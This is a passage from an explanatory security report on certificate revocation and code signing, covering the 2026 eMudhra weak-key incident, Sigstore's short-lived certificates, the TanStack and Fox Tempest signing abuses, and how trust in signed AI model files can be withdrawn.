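⌊d / 2³⁷⁶⌋,

which is always less than 256. An attacker could take the public key from the certificate, compute 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and stop at the match after at most 255 attempts. Punto Informatico's *Windows 11* lists the eight private keys: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered them on a laptop in less than a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*.

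eMudhra now had a strong and a weak version of each of the eight keys, with almost identical labels. Its staff chose the weak versions when they prepared the certificates. Six of the eight intermediate CAs were for TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites and other servers, and two were for code signing.

### Why nobody noticed for almost 18 months

A signature made with the private key 4 is mathematically valid. A verifier computes the same equation whatever the size of the private key, so any test that only checked signatures would have passed. eMudhra's ceremony did not include a test of the keys' strength, and nobody compared the public keys in the certificates with those of the original keys. eMudhra admitted in its report that either check would have exposed the fault.

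The certificates then passed two cycles of WebTrust, the independent audit that CAs undergo. eMudhra pointed out that the browser makers' rules did not require the missing checks, which may explain why the auditors did not ask for them. That is a poor excuse for the company, because the researcher found the weak keys by checking a public database of CA certificates, and eMudhra or its auditors could have done the same at any time since 2025.

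There had also been a warning. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), a record of CA problems on Mozilla's public bug tracker, shows that on 29 May 2025 the company published revocation lists for the six new TLS intermediate CAs with signatures that failed verification. Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but eMudhra's filters quarantined the message. Sectigo wrote again on 5 June, and eMudhra replaced the lists with correctly signed ones the next day. It blamed the error on a manual process that had used the wrong keys.

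The first lists were probably signed with the strong keys, which did not match the weak keys in the certificates. If so, eMudhra fixed the error by switching to the weak keys. In NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*, Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, accused eMudhra of doing this. The automatic checks that eMudhra introduced afterwards would not have helped, because they tested whether each signature matched the certificate.

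### How the blocks spread in October 2026

A researcher using the name Wayne found the weak keys on 17 October 2026. As proof, he signed a short message with each key and sent the result to eMudhra and the four largest makers of browsers and operating systems. Mozilla's block reached Firefox in under three hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates*, and Google blocked the certificates in Chrome the same day. eMudhra revoked them on 18 October, within 14 hours of the report. Mozilla made the problem public on 20 October.

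Firefox and Chrome get their block lists in the background, so their users did not have to do anything. Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026) notes that Mozilla also released new versions of Firefox for people whose settings prevent them from receiving the list. Software outside the browser often took longer to protect. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* listed the corrected versions of programming tools, and hoakley (2026) followed the changes to macOS in *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update*. The table shows when protection became available for different kinds of software.

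| Software | Date in 2026 | What the user's computer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | 17 October | A new block list, delivered in the background |
| Safari, Mail and apps that use Apple's security frameworks | 19 October | A new block list, delivered in the background |
| Android | 19 October | An update through Google Play Services |
| Python programs that use the certifi package | 19 October | certifi version 2026.10.19 |
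| Windows | 20 October | A new list of disallowed certificates |
| Programs written in Go | 20 October | A copy rebuilt with a corrected version of Go |
| curl, git and similar tools on macOS 15, 26 and 27 | 9 November | A macOS update |
| The same tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | 20 November | An update to Apple's malware remover |

Go is the best case. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) explains that the Go team added a list of the eight keys to the part of the language that checks certificates. A program built before then does not contain the list, so its developer has to rebuild it and each user has to install the new copy.

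Root.cz listed fixes as still in progress for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and for a certificate package used with PHP. Its list didn't include Java, so Java users can't use it to find a corrected version.

### How Windows blocked the two code-signing CAs

The two code-signing intermediate CAs mattered mainly for Windows, because Microsoft trusted them and Apple's frameworks did not. Mozilla's and Google's block lists covered only the six TLS intermediate CAs, since browsers use certificates to identify websites. Until Microsoft acted, anyone could have made a code-signing certificate in any company's name and used it to sign Windows malware.

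Microsoft put all eight intermediate CAs on Windows' Disallowed Certificate Trust List, according to TecnoAndroid's *Windows revoca i certificati eMudhra con chiavi compromesse* (2026). Clubic's *Une erreur cryptographique vieille de 18 mois* gives the date as 20 October. Because the list names the intermediate CAs, Windows can reject a forged certificate without knowing its serial number or the publisher's name. Microsoft also sent Edge a separate block list that covered only the TLS certificates.

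Most Windows computers fetch the disallowed list automatically. Others have no internet connection, cannot reach Microsoft's certificate service or have automatic updates of the list switched off. Microsoft published special updates for these computers on 26 October, including KB5134133 for recent versions of Windows 11 and KB5134125 for Windows 10. Punto Informatico points out that Windows Update does not deliver them. An administrator has to learn that they exist, download the right one from Microsoft's online catalogue and install it.

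The special updates go further than the disallowed list by removing seven certificates from those Windows trusts: six eMudhra roots of the "G3" family and a cross-signed certificate named AAA Certificate Services. All eight weak keys belonged to the G3 family, so the removals should leave the two code-signing CAs without a trusted root even on a computer that never received the disallowed list.

eMudhra's own revocation is a weaker defence, because Windows typically follows soft fail. A revocation dated 18 October 2026 could also leave malware with earlier timestamps valid. A hard revocation would cost nothing here, since eMudhra maintains that none of the eight had issued a certificate to a customer.

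That was fortunate, because if a busy code-signing CA had made the same mistake, Microsoft would have had to choose between leaving Windows open to forgeries and disabling the software of every publisher the CA had served.

### The tools that kept accepting forged certificates

The TLS keys also created a risk for downloaded software, because many developers fetch code and AI models with tools that ignored the blocks. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) lists curl, git, python3, ruby, perl and openssl among these tools. On a Mac, they check certificates against cert.pem, a file of trusted roots. If a certificate chains to a root in this file, the tools don't check Apple's block list or whether a CA has revoked the certificate.

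Suppose a developer in a café runs a Python script that downloads an AI model, and an attacker controls the café's network.

1. The attacker has already used one of the weak keys to forge a TLS certificate for the download site.
2. When the script connects, the attacker intercepts the connection and presents the forged certificate.
3. The script finds that the chain leads to a root in cert.pem and accepts the connection as genuine.
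4. The attacker sends an altered model, and the script saves it without a warning.

Safari on the same Mac would have refused to connect. The script could still have detected the change if the publisher had signed the model and the script had checked the signature against a key it already trusted. Without such a signature, the download depends entirely on TLS.

Removing eMudhra's root from the file does not solve the problem, because Sectigo had cross-signed the six TLS intermediate CAs, issuing a second certificate for each of the same keys. Each key therefore had two chains, one to eMudhra's root and the other to AAA Certificate Services, a much older root. (Help Net Security reported that Sectigo had cross-signed all eight intermediate CAs, but Apple's list of certificates shows only these six.) eMudhra and Sectigo revoked the certificates, but tools that do not check for revocation could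 still accept either chain.

Apple published commands for administrators who wanted to remove both roots by hand. It warned that the tools might then be unable to verify websites whose CAs had sound keys but depended on these roots. A macOS update could also restore the old file. Most people presumably waited for Apple's correction, which arrived 20 days after the public announcement for the three newest versions of macOS and 31 days after for older ones. Macs running macOS 10.14 or earlier still need the manual fix.

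Other systems have the same weakness. Mediasat's *Eight TLS certificates with weak keys threaten internet security* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, quotes Filippo Valsorda, who helps maintain Go's cryptography. He expects problems to persist for a long time in internet-connected devices, forgotten Linux machines, command-line tools with their own lists of roots, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. An administrator can update a server's operating system and still have old roots in every container on it. Mediasat also reports that Edge on Windows 10 was still connecting to the test sites when Ars Technica published its article, although Microsoft had already begun its block.

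### Could public records reveal a forgery?

Nobody has confirmed any misuse of the weak keys, and eMudhra found no sign of abuse or a break-in. This is only limited evidence that the keys weren't misused, because a forger could have done all the work on a laptop with a public certificate, leaving no record in eMudhra's systems.

Transparency logs, which are public, append-only records of certificates, give better evidence about websites. The major browsers reject a TLS certificate without proof of logging. Google found no certificates from the six TLS intermediate CAs in the logs before it blocked them, according to The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026). It is therefore unlikely that anyone successfully used a forged certificate against an up-to-date browser.

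The logs are much weaker evidence about attacks on other programs. Many of these do not require proof that a certificate was logged, so an attacker targeting them had no reason to log it. The researchers acknowledge in their advisory, quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*, that they do not know whether anyone attacked such programs. India's technology ministry, however, described the effect on Indian websites and apps as very limited and very short. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* questioned, seemingly with good reason, how the ministry could know this when anyone could have used the keys since April 2025.

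Another attack that autumn shows how useful the logs are when they apply. In September 2026, attackers who had taken over the internet registries for Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa obtained at least 12 TLS certificates for Google and YouTube addresses. Akamai's *When DNS Trust Breaks* (2026) reports that the certificates appeared in the logs between 22 and 27 September and that the CAs had revoked all 12 by 1 October. The logs also contained unauthorised certificates for other companies' addresses, and Google alerted those companies.

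Code signing had no comparable register of certificates when Kim and colleagues studied it, and Windows accepts signed programs without proof that their certificates appear in a log. Google's finding does not cover the two code-signing CAs. A forged code-signing certificate would probably be discovered only if somebody found a file signed with it.

Such a file would at least be easy to recognise. Neither code-signing CA had issued a certificate to a customer, so any publisher's certificate validly signed by one of them must be a forgery. Antivirus companies and malware libraries could search their collections for the names of the two CAs, without first deciding whether each file is harmful. Finding nothing would be reassuring but not conclusive, since those collections are incomplete.

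### Withdrawing trust from the whole company

Blocking the eight intermediate CAs did not help programs that never receive block lists. Mozilla therefore also removed the eMudhra root above the six TLS intermediate CAs from its list of trusted roots, which many other programs copy. Apple blocked the same root on 23 October, and Google scheduled its removal from Chrome for 27 October.

eMudhra estimated that customers would need to replace about 30,000 certificates under the root. In The Tribune's *eMudhra attributes certificate security incident to human error*, co-founder Kaushik Srinivasan attributed about that many to a single customer in the United States. None of those certificates came from the eight weak intermediate CAs. The customer had to replace them because some software could not receive revocations for the eight CAs' certificates, and the only way to make it stop trusting them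 was to remove the root.

eMudhra initially argued that the damage ended there. On 19 October it assured browser makers that the eight RSA keys from the same ceremony, which use a different kind of mathematics, had taken another path through the script and were safe. On 7 November it revoked those as well. The script had not shortened them, but their secret values had passed through the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer, outside the protection of the hardware module. The company could no longer show that it had handled them according to its own rules. One of the eight RSA intermediate CAs had issued 130 certificates, including some for universities and colleges.

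The reversal supports the decision to look beyond the first eight keys. A CA that has just discovered a serious mistake may not yet know how far it extends, and verifiers have to rely on its account of events they cannot inspect. Microsoft announced that it would remove eMudhra's ten remaining roots from Windows, Edge and its Azure cloud service from 16 November. Apple set 30 November as the date it would stop trusting any of the company's certificates, according to eMudhra. Google and Mozilla chose to keep trusting existing certificates under the older roots until they expire, which gives customers more time but relies on eMudhra's handling of its older keys.

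By then eMudhra's board had voted, on 22 October, to stop selling TLS certificates worldwide. The company promised to keep its revocation services running until all of its TLS certificates have expired or customers have replaced them, as The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports. That is long enough for websites, but it would be too short for any code-signing certificates the company has issued, because signatures on timestamped programs stay valid after the certificates expire. If one of these certificates were found on malware after eMudhra closed its revocation services, it would be a ghost certificate, like StartCom's.

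## Do certificates that last minutes or days remove the need for revocation?

Attackers could use Nvidia's signing keys in 2022, years after the certificates had expired, because copies of the keys still existed. If a publisher destroyed each key minutes after using it, nobody could steal it later. Sigstore, a free open-source signing system, works this way, and Microsoft runs a service for Windows publishers with certificates that last three days. Signed files in both systems have to stay valid after their certificates expire, so both rely on a trusted record of when each file was signed, which also keeps the signatures on malware valid.

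### How Sigstore signs and verifies a file

Sigstore ties signatures to online accounts, such as those of Google, Microsoft or GitHub. It has its own CA, Fulcio, and a transparency log of signatures, Rekor. Suppose a developer with the address dev@example.com wants to sign a package. Sigstore's *Overview* and *Certificate Issuing Overview* describe the process.

1. The developer's signing tool creates a pair of keys in the computer's memory.
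2. The developer logs in to the account, and the account provider returns an identity token, a signed message that confirms who has logged in.
3. The tool sends Fulcio the token and the public key. It also signs part of the token to prove that it holds the private key.
4. Fulcio checks the provider's signature on the token, then issues a certificate that binds the public key to dev@example.com. It records the certificate in a separate public log. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes.
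5. The tool signs the package and sends the package's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which records them along with the time.
6. The tool discards the private key.

An automated build workflow can do the same. It gets its token from the service that runs it, such as GitHub Actions, and the certificate names the workflow instead of an email address.

Verification is identity-based, so the verifier needs to know the expected account or workflow in advance, but not the key. It checks that Fulcio issued and logged the certificate, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that the signature matches the file. It then uses the Rekor entry to check that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute validity period.

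Windows tests a timestamped program in the same way, but it can also take into account a revocation date for the publisher's certificate, which Sigstore doesn't have. A Sigstore signature made in May 2026 will pass in 2030 if the verifier still trusts the identity and Sigstore's own keys.

The identity check is essential because anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Fulcio. A verifier that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would learn only that the signer had logged in to some account.

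The time of signing also has to be right. In version 1 of Rekor, it comes from the log's own clock, and Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that the log could change it without anyone noticing. Version 2 gets the time from a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore planned to make version 2 the default but later decided to keep version 1 for the foreseeable future because the change would break some existing tools. Signing tools that use version 1 can still get a separate timestamp. An attacker who controlled Rekor could make an expired certificate look current, but would also need the matching private key, which an honest publisher has discarded.

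### What discarding the key prevents

Sigstore's *Security Model*, part of Fulcio's documentation, gives two reasons for avoiding long-lived certificates. Publishers would have to keep private keys safe for years, and revocation "doesn't scale well". Discarding the keys solves the first problem, because a thief who copies everything on a publisher's computer a month after a release will not find the key that signed it. A thief with access to the computer during signing can copy the key, but has at most ten minutes to use it.

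But someone who takes over the developer's account can ask Fulcio for a new certificate whenever they want. Suppose a thief gets into the account at 9:00 a.m., obtains a certificate that expires at 9:10 and signs malware at 9:02. The developer recovers the account at noon. The thief can no longer sign anything, but the malware still passes every check, because the certificate names the developer and was valid when the thief signed the malware.

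Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists account compromise as something Sigstore does not handle and recommends that account providers offer a way to recover from it. It also urges publishers to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Sigstore cannot enforce this because the login protocol does not show whether an account has two-factor authentication.

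Detecting misuse is up to the publisher. Fulcio does not watch its own log for suspicious certificates, according to Sigstore's *Security model*, and if nobody else watches the logs, misuse may go unnoticed. Sigstore provides a free monitoring tool that can search the log for a particular email address or workflow. In the example, it could alert the developer to the 9:02 signature, which the developer did not make. This works only if the developer has set up the tool and reads the alerts.

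The verifier's policy has to deal with the malware the thief has already signed. Sigstore lists "How do you handle revocation?" among the questions such a policy should answer, and suggests that a small organisation might keep a block list of withdrawn files. *Don't Panic*, Sigstore's guide to dealing with a compromised account, explains that how to block the malware depends on the policy and the tools that enforce it. Removing dev@example.com from the list of trusted signers would stop the malware, but would also block all the developer's earlier packages. Blocking the malware by its hash avoids that, but every verifier has to receive the hash.

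Sigstore makes it easier to identify which files to block. When a CA sets a revocation date for a stolen Windows key, it can only take into account malware that has already been found. A Sigstore verifier should reject any file without a Rekor entry, so the thief must log the hash of every file they want verifiers to accept. Once the developer knows when the thief had the account, they can use the log to list every signature made during that time, including those on files the thief has not yet released.

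Sigstore can also revoke its own keys, such as Fulcio's. Five people from different organisations hold the root keys, and three of them must sign any change. Verifiers receive the changes through The Update Framework, a system for secure updates, and can detect an attacker who tries to keep them on an old version. Sigstore's designers kept revocation for Fulcio's keys, which last much longer than ten minutes.

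How well this works depends on whether people set up their verifiers correctly. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examined about 3,900 GitHub discussions of problems reported by users of Sigstore and four similar systems between November 2021 and November 2025. Complaints were especially common about command-line tools, policy configuration and verification. The paper concluded that these systems spare publishers from managing keys but create new work elsewhere. Counts of complaints do not show how many verifiers skip the identity check. But Sigstore relies on its users to handle revocation through policy and verification, so their difficulties with these tasks suggest that revocation may be unreliable.

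### When the build workflow is compromised

The 11 May 2026 attack on TanStack, which later forced OpenAI to replace its certificates, is a good test of identity-based signing. TanStack published its packages through npm, the main JavaScript registry, which uses Sigstore to record the workflow that built each package. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, explains how the attacker got malware through this process.

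The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, although nobody had approved the change. The code altered a cache that TanStack's release workflow later used. When the release workflow ran, the attacker's code read an identity token from the computer's memory and used it to publish the malware.

According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. That is less than the life of one Fulcio certificate. All the packages had valid signatures that named TanStack's real repository and release workflow, so a verifier that checked for the expected identity would have accepted them.

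Watching the log for unfamiliar names would not have helped either, because the name was the right one. Another clue was that both runs of the release workflow failed, yet packages appeared while they were running. SLSA estimates that an alert for this would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders, the first of whom reported it after about 20 minutes, according to devtake.

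The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the packages carried valid proof of SLSA Level 3. The SLSA project objects that the signatures were valid but the build system did not meet that level. Level 3 requires that one build cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing credentials, and the project argues that this protection would have prevented the attack. npm's records meet only Level 2, which ties a package to its source but does not require isolated builds.

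SLSA seems right on this point. Isolating builds would have stopped the attacker from getting a signature, whereas a shorter-lived certificate would have made no difference. If the build process gives identical results each time, a third party could also have exposed the malware by building the packages from the same source code on its own computers and comparing the two versions.

### Fox Tempest and the three-day certificates

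Microsoft's Artifact Signing, formerly called Trusted Signing, signs Windows programs for paying customers. Microsoft keeps the keys in tamper-resistant hardware and never hands them over. The service renews each customer's certificate daily, and each one lasts 72 hours, according to Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management*. Storing the keys this way makes them very hard to steal, and the short certificate lifetime means a stolen key would soon be useless.

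Criminals got round these protections by signing up as customers. By March 2025, security researchers had found malware signed with three-day certificates from the service, SC Media reported. A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest then turned the practice into a business. According to Microsoft (2026), the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the service's identity checks. It used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to create more than a thousand certificates.

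From May 2025, Fox Tempest ran a website where other criminals could upload malware and have it signed. In February 2026 it began giving them access to rented virtual machines that it had already set up for signing. Customers paid thousands of dollars. One of them, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, bought advertisements aimed at people searching for Microsoft Teams. The advertisements led to a fake installer with a genuine signature, which gave the group remote access to the victim's computer. In some cases the group then installed ransomware.

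Fox Tempest could keep signing malware with short-lived certificates because the service supplied a new one every day. The expiry of a certificate also did not disable malware that was already signed. Microsoft published a picture of one of the group's certificates, which was valid from 19 to 22 February 2026. If the group timestamped a file on 20 February, Windows can accept it long after the 22nd, because Windows checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of the timestamp. According to Microsoft's documentation for the service, such a signature stays valid unless somebody revokes the certificate.

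Microsoft calls timestamps critical for these certificates, because without them the signatures on legitimate programs would also fail within three days.

The technical details that Microsoft released suggest that the files stayed in use for weeks after their certificates expired. Microsoft first saw two certificates on 18 and 21 March 2026. Both must have expired by 24 March, but Microsoft was still seeing them on 11 May, about seven weeks later. It did not report whether Windows still accepted the signatures by then.

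Closing Fox Tempest's accounts could stop new signatures but not cancel old ones. Microsoft's *Artifact Signing FAQ* states that deleting an account does not affect certificates already used to sign files. Microsoft therefore had to revoke the certificates. It began before May 2026 and had revoked more than 1,000 by 19 May. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the group kept adapting as Microsoft revoked certificates and disabled accounts. In May, Microsoft also took the group to court in New York, seized its website and shut down hundreds of its virtual machines. Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another signing service.

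Zhao and colleagues found 2,072 revoked certificates in their whole collection of signed Windows malware, so this one group required about half as many revocations. A CA can cancel months of a criminal's signatures by revoking one ordinary certificate, but when the criminal gets a new certificate every day, Microsoft may need dozens of revocations to do the same. If it misses one, the signatures on that day's malware stay valid.

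On the other hand, each revocation does less damage. If a thief uses an honest publisher's account for one day, Microsoft can revoke that day's certificate and leave the publisher's other releases alone. Microsoft's *Revoke a certificate profile in Trusted Signing* explains that the revocation date must fall within the certificate's life. The date can therefore be wrong by three days at most, while some dates on ordinary certificates were off by years.

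A short-lived certificate will usually have expired by the time it is revoked, since malware often goes undetected for weeks. The CA/Browser Forum's requirement to keep revoked certificates on the revocation list after they expire is therefore especially important for these certificates. The revocation also has to reach the user's computer, and soft fail or missing checks can prevent it from taking effect there.

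### The new limit on certificate lifetimes

Most code-signing certificates last much longer than three days. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) reduced the maximum lifetime from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued from 1 March 2026. Microsoft proposed the change. Seven CAs voted for it, two abstained and none opposed. Coclin of DigiCert, in *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change* (2025), describes it as part of an effort to encourage automation and make the supply of software more secure. The Forum has since adopted one more code-signing ballot, which does not concern lifetimes, and its *Code Signing Certificate Working Group Ballots* listed no others under consideration in July 2026.

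If a thief copies a key at a random moment in the life of a certificate that lasts L days, the certificate has L/2 days left on average. If the publisher releases one program a week, a hard revocation breaks at most L/7 programs. Limiting the certificate's life can reduce both numbers.

| Certificate life | Average time left for the thief | Weekly releases that a hard revocation can break |
|---|---|---|
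| 39 months (about 1,187 days) | 594 days | 170 |
| 460 days | 230 days | 66 |
| 72 hours | 36 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 |

The new limit cuts both figures by about 60%. The drop in broken programs may matter more, because CAs hesitate to revoke certificates that legitimate software depends on. But 230 days is still ample time for a thief. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, malware signed with stolen keys went undetected for less than a third of that time on average.

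The change will also take time, because a CA could still issue a 39-month certificate on 28 February 2026 that will not expire until May 2029. The limit does not affect malware that already has a timestamp, and it would not have hindered Fox Tempest, whose certificates were valid for much less time than the limit allows.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the danger from keys stolen after the publisher has finished with them, and a key that lasts only minutes almost eliminates it. They do not help when the wrong person gets a signature while the certificate is current, whether through a stolen login, a hijacked build workflow or a false identity. These files remain valid until somebody revokes the certificate or blocks the files. Windows can look up Microsoft's revocations for Artifact Signing, but Sigstore has no standard channel for revoking publishers' certificates, so each registry or organisation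 that relies on it has to build its own.

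## Can trust in a signed AI model file be withdrawn?

An AI model reaches its users as a folder of files. The largest contain the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Smaller ones contain settings, prompt templates and the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. A publisher can sign the whole folder with OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format developed through the Open Source Security Foundation.

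A publisher may need to withdraw a signed model because a thief used the signing key or because the model turns out to be harmful. Deleting it from the registry stops new downloads but leaves existing copies in place. Many people also run converted copies that the original publisher never signed.

### What an OMS signature covers

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods suit models poorly. If a publisher signs the model folder as a single block, they have to sign it again after every small change to a settings file, and a user who needs one file has to download and check the whole folder. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine genuine files from different versions and every signature will still pass.

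OMS signs a list of the files instead. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it, the signing tool hashes each file and writes the results into a manifest. For files f₁ to fₙ at the paths p₁ to pₙ, this gives

manifest = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}, and s = Sign(private key, manifest).

The tool saves the manifest and its signature in a separate file, called a detached signature, that accompanies the model. This file also holds the public key, certificates or log entry needed for verification. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. In a Red Hat demonstration with an IBM model, verification failed after somebody deleted one settings file from the signed folder.

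*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), classifies a signature on a model file as an integrity claim. Like a signature on a program, it does not show that the contents are safe. It also does not show how the publisher trained the model.

### What each signing method checks

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* can sign a model with a Sigstore identity (the default), a certificate or a bare key.

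To verify a model signed through Sigstore, the user gives the tool the publisher's account name and login provider. The tool then checks the certificate and the log entry, as it does for any other Sigstore-signed file. If a thief takes over the account and signs an altered model, that model keeps passing these checks until the user's own policy rejects it.

With the certificate method, the user supplies the certificate of a CA they trust, which may be their own company's, and the tool checks that the publisher's certificate leads back to it. A publisher whose key is stolen can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, but this helps only if the tool checks for revocations. Sigstore's *Releases*, the notes on each version up to 1.1.1, mention neither CRLs nor OCSP. The instructions for two variants of the tool, securesign's *Model Transparency* and sampras343's *Model Transparency Go*, show no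 option for either.

The code may still check for revocation, because instructions can leave things out. A company that relies on the certificate method could find out by signing a test model, revoking the certificate and then verifying the model, much as Avast did with the Windows kernel. Until it does, it should assume that revocation has no effect.

When a publisher signs a model without Sigstore, the material for checking the signature is just the public key or the certificate chain, according to Red Hat, with no trusted timestamp. A verifier that did learn of a revocation could not tell whether the publisher had signed the model before or after the revocation date, so it would have to accept or reject everything signed with the certificate.

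Notation, a tool for signing packages in container registries, deliberately treats every revocation much like a hard revocation, rejecting all signatures made with the revoked certificate, even those made before the revocation. It uses timestamps to keep signatures valid after a certificate expires, but not after it is revoked. The Notary Project, which develops Notation, reasons that the revocation date may not match the date of the compromise.

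Notation can check CRLs, but adding that feature introduced faults. GitLab's *notation-go's timestamp signature generation lacks certificate revocation check* reports that auditors found the tool did not check whether the certificates behind its timestamps had been revoked. The program could also crash if it failed to save a downloaded CRL. CoSAI considers Notary's approach unsuitable for large models, so model publishers cannot simply switch to it.

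A bare key isn't issued by a certificate authority (CA), so there is no official list where its revocation could appear. Each user keeps a copy of the public key, and if the private key is stolen, the publisher has to persuade every user to delete that copy. Since version 1.1.0, the tool can sign with keys held in hardware devices, which makes the keys harder to steal.

### Who signs models, and who checks the signatures?

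Withdrawing trust in a signature protects only users who check it. The best-documented signer is the chip maker Nvidia, which distributes models through its NGC catalogue. According to CoSAI, every Nvidia model published there since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps to lead the signing project, said that Nvidia signs the models it publishes itself and that Google was working on a prototype.

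Signing was much less established at the large public registries. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first stable version and noted that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed that registries check signatures on upload and show the result on the model's page. It also suggested building signing into PyTorch and TensorFlow, which developers use to train and run models. Later in 2025, CoSAI still wrote only that registries "should" verify signatures.

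The user normally has to run a separate command to verify the signature before loading the model. A model loader cannot easily verify it automatically, because it must be given the expected signer's identity. According to securesign's instructions, verification has no workable default settings, although signing does.

Companies can automate the check on their own systems, where they know which publishers they trust. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that validates models on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers.

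Automation also depends on the tool reporting failures correctly. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could detect a bad signature but still report that verification had passed. It also returned a success exit code, so a script relying on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

The same update restored support for an experimental signature format, because production systems already contained models signed that way. To keep those signatures valid, the developers reproduced the old format's bugs. Microsoft tolerated old drivers for a similar reason. Once people depend on signed files, it is hard to stop accepting them, even when the only problem is an outdated format.

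### A stolen key and three copies

Suppose a company publishes a model that summarises medical letters. On 1 June a thief steals the company's signing key and its password for a model registry, alters the weights so that the summaries omit certain allergies, signs the result and uploads it as a new version. By 5 June a university has copied the altered model to its public mirror, a hospital group has stored it in an internal cache, and an engineer has carried it on a disk to a clinic's offline server. All three organisations check the signature on arrival, and it passes.

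The publisher discovers the theft on 20 June. It warns its customers and tells the registry, which deletes the altered model. The table shows what the publisher and its users can do under each signing method. Sigstore has no lasting key to steal, so in that case the thief is assumed to have taken over the publisher's account.

| Method | How to find everything the thief signed | How to stop the altered model | Genuine models that this also blocks |
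|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | Search the public log | Block the hashes of the thief's files | None |
| Certificate | Wait for copies to turn up | Reject the certificate | All those signed with it |
| Bare key | Wait for copies to turn up | Delete the public key | All those signed with it |

The university's mirror may keep offering the model even if the registry deletes it. Checking the signature again would not help. Under Sigstore, the certificate still names the right account and the log still contains the entry. Under the bare-key method, the university's copy of the public key still matches. Under the certificate method, the altered model would also pass unless the university has added a revocation check.

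The hospital group can respond more easily because its administrators can change the policy for the whole cache at once. CoSAI recommends checking a model after downloading it and again immediately before loading it. The second check would catch the altered model on every computer in the group, but only after an administrator had read the publisher's warning and updated the policy. If the group checks models only when they enter the cache, employees will keep receiving the altered one.

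With the certificate method, withdrawing trust from one publisher is awkward for the administrators. The tool accepts any certificate under the CA they supply, so removing the CA would also block every other publisher it has certified. The tool can display a signing certificate's fingerprint, a short value that identifies the certificate, and the administrators could check this against their own block list.

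The clinic's server receives no warning. A Sigstore signature file includes proof that the log contains the signature, so the server can complete the check without a connection and will get the same result in July as it did on 5 June. Bringing in an updated revocation list would help only if the verifier could read one. Somebody has to visit the clinic and delete the model or change the policy.

Withdrawing trust therefore depends mostly on the publisher's warning under all three methods. With Sigstore, the publisher can use the log to identify everything the thief signed, whereas a publisher whose certificate key or bare key was stolen has no such record.

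### Withdrawing one bad model

Suppose no one has stolen the publisher's key, but months after signing a model, the publisher learns that someone had poisoned the model's training data. Revoking the certificate would block the publisher's other models too, even though they are sound. A publisher might hesitate to do that, for the same reason that CAs hesitate to revoke certificates for popular Windows software.

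The publisher needs to withdraw the model by its hash. Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* argues that Sigstore supports this kind of selective revocation because the log shows exactly what somebody signed. The log does identify the model, but the entry stays there, so each user's policy still has to block the model.

OMS makes the policy fairly easy to write. A tool can combine all the hashes in a manifest into one value that identifies the whole model, and securesign's variant has a command that calculates it. Blocking the hashes of the weight files is safer than blocking this value, which will be different for a user who downloads only some of the files. An attacker could avoid the block list by changing a single byte of the weights, but the signature check would then fail.

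A withdrawal notice signed by the publisher and stored beside the model's original signature would not reliably reach verifiers. Copies made before the publisher issued the notice will not contain it, anyone can leave it out of a later copy, and a verifier cannot tell that it is missing. CoSAI wants OMS to carry many kinds of signed claims, such as test results, and ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* discusses how to store several of them with a model as it moves from its developer to Hugging Face and then to a company. Storing claims this way works for those in the model's favour, because whoever passes on the model has a reason to include them.

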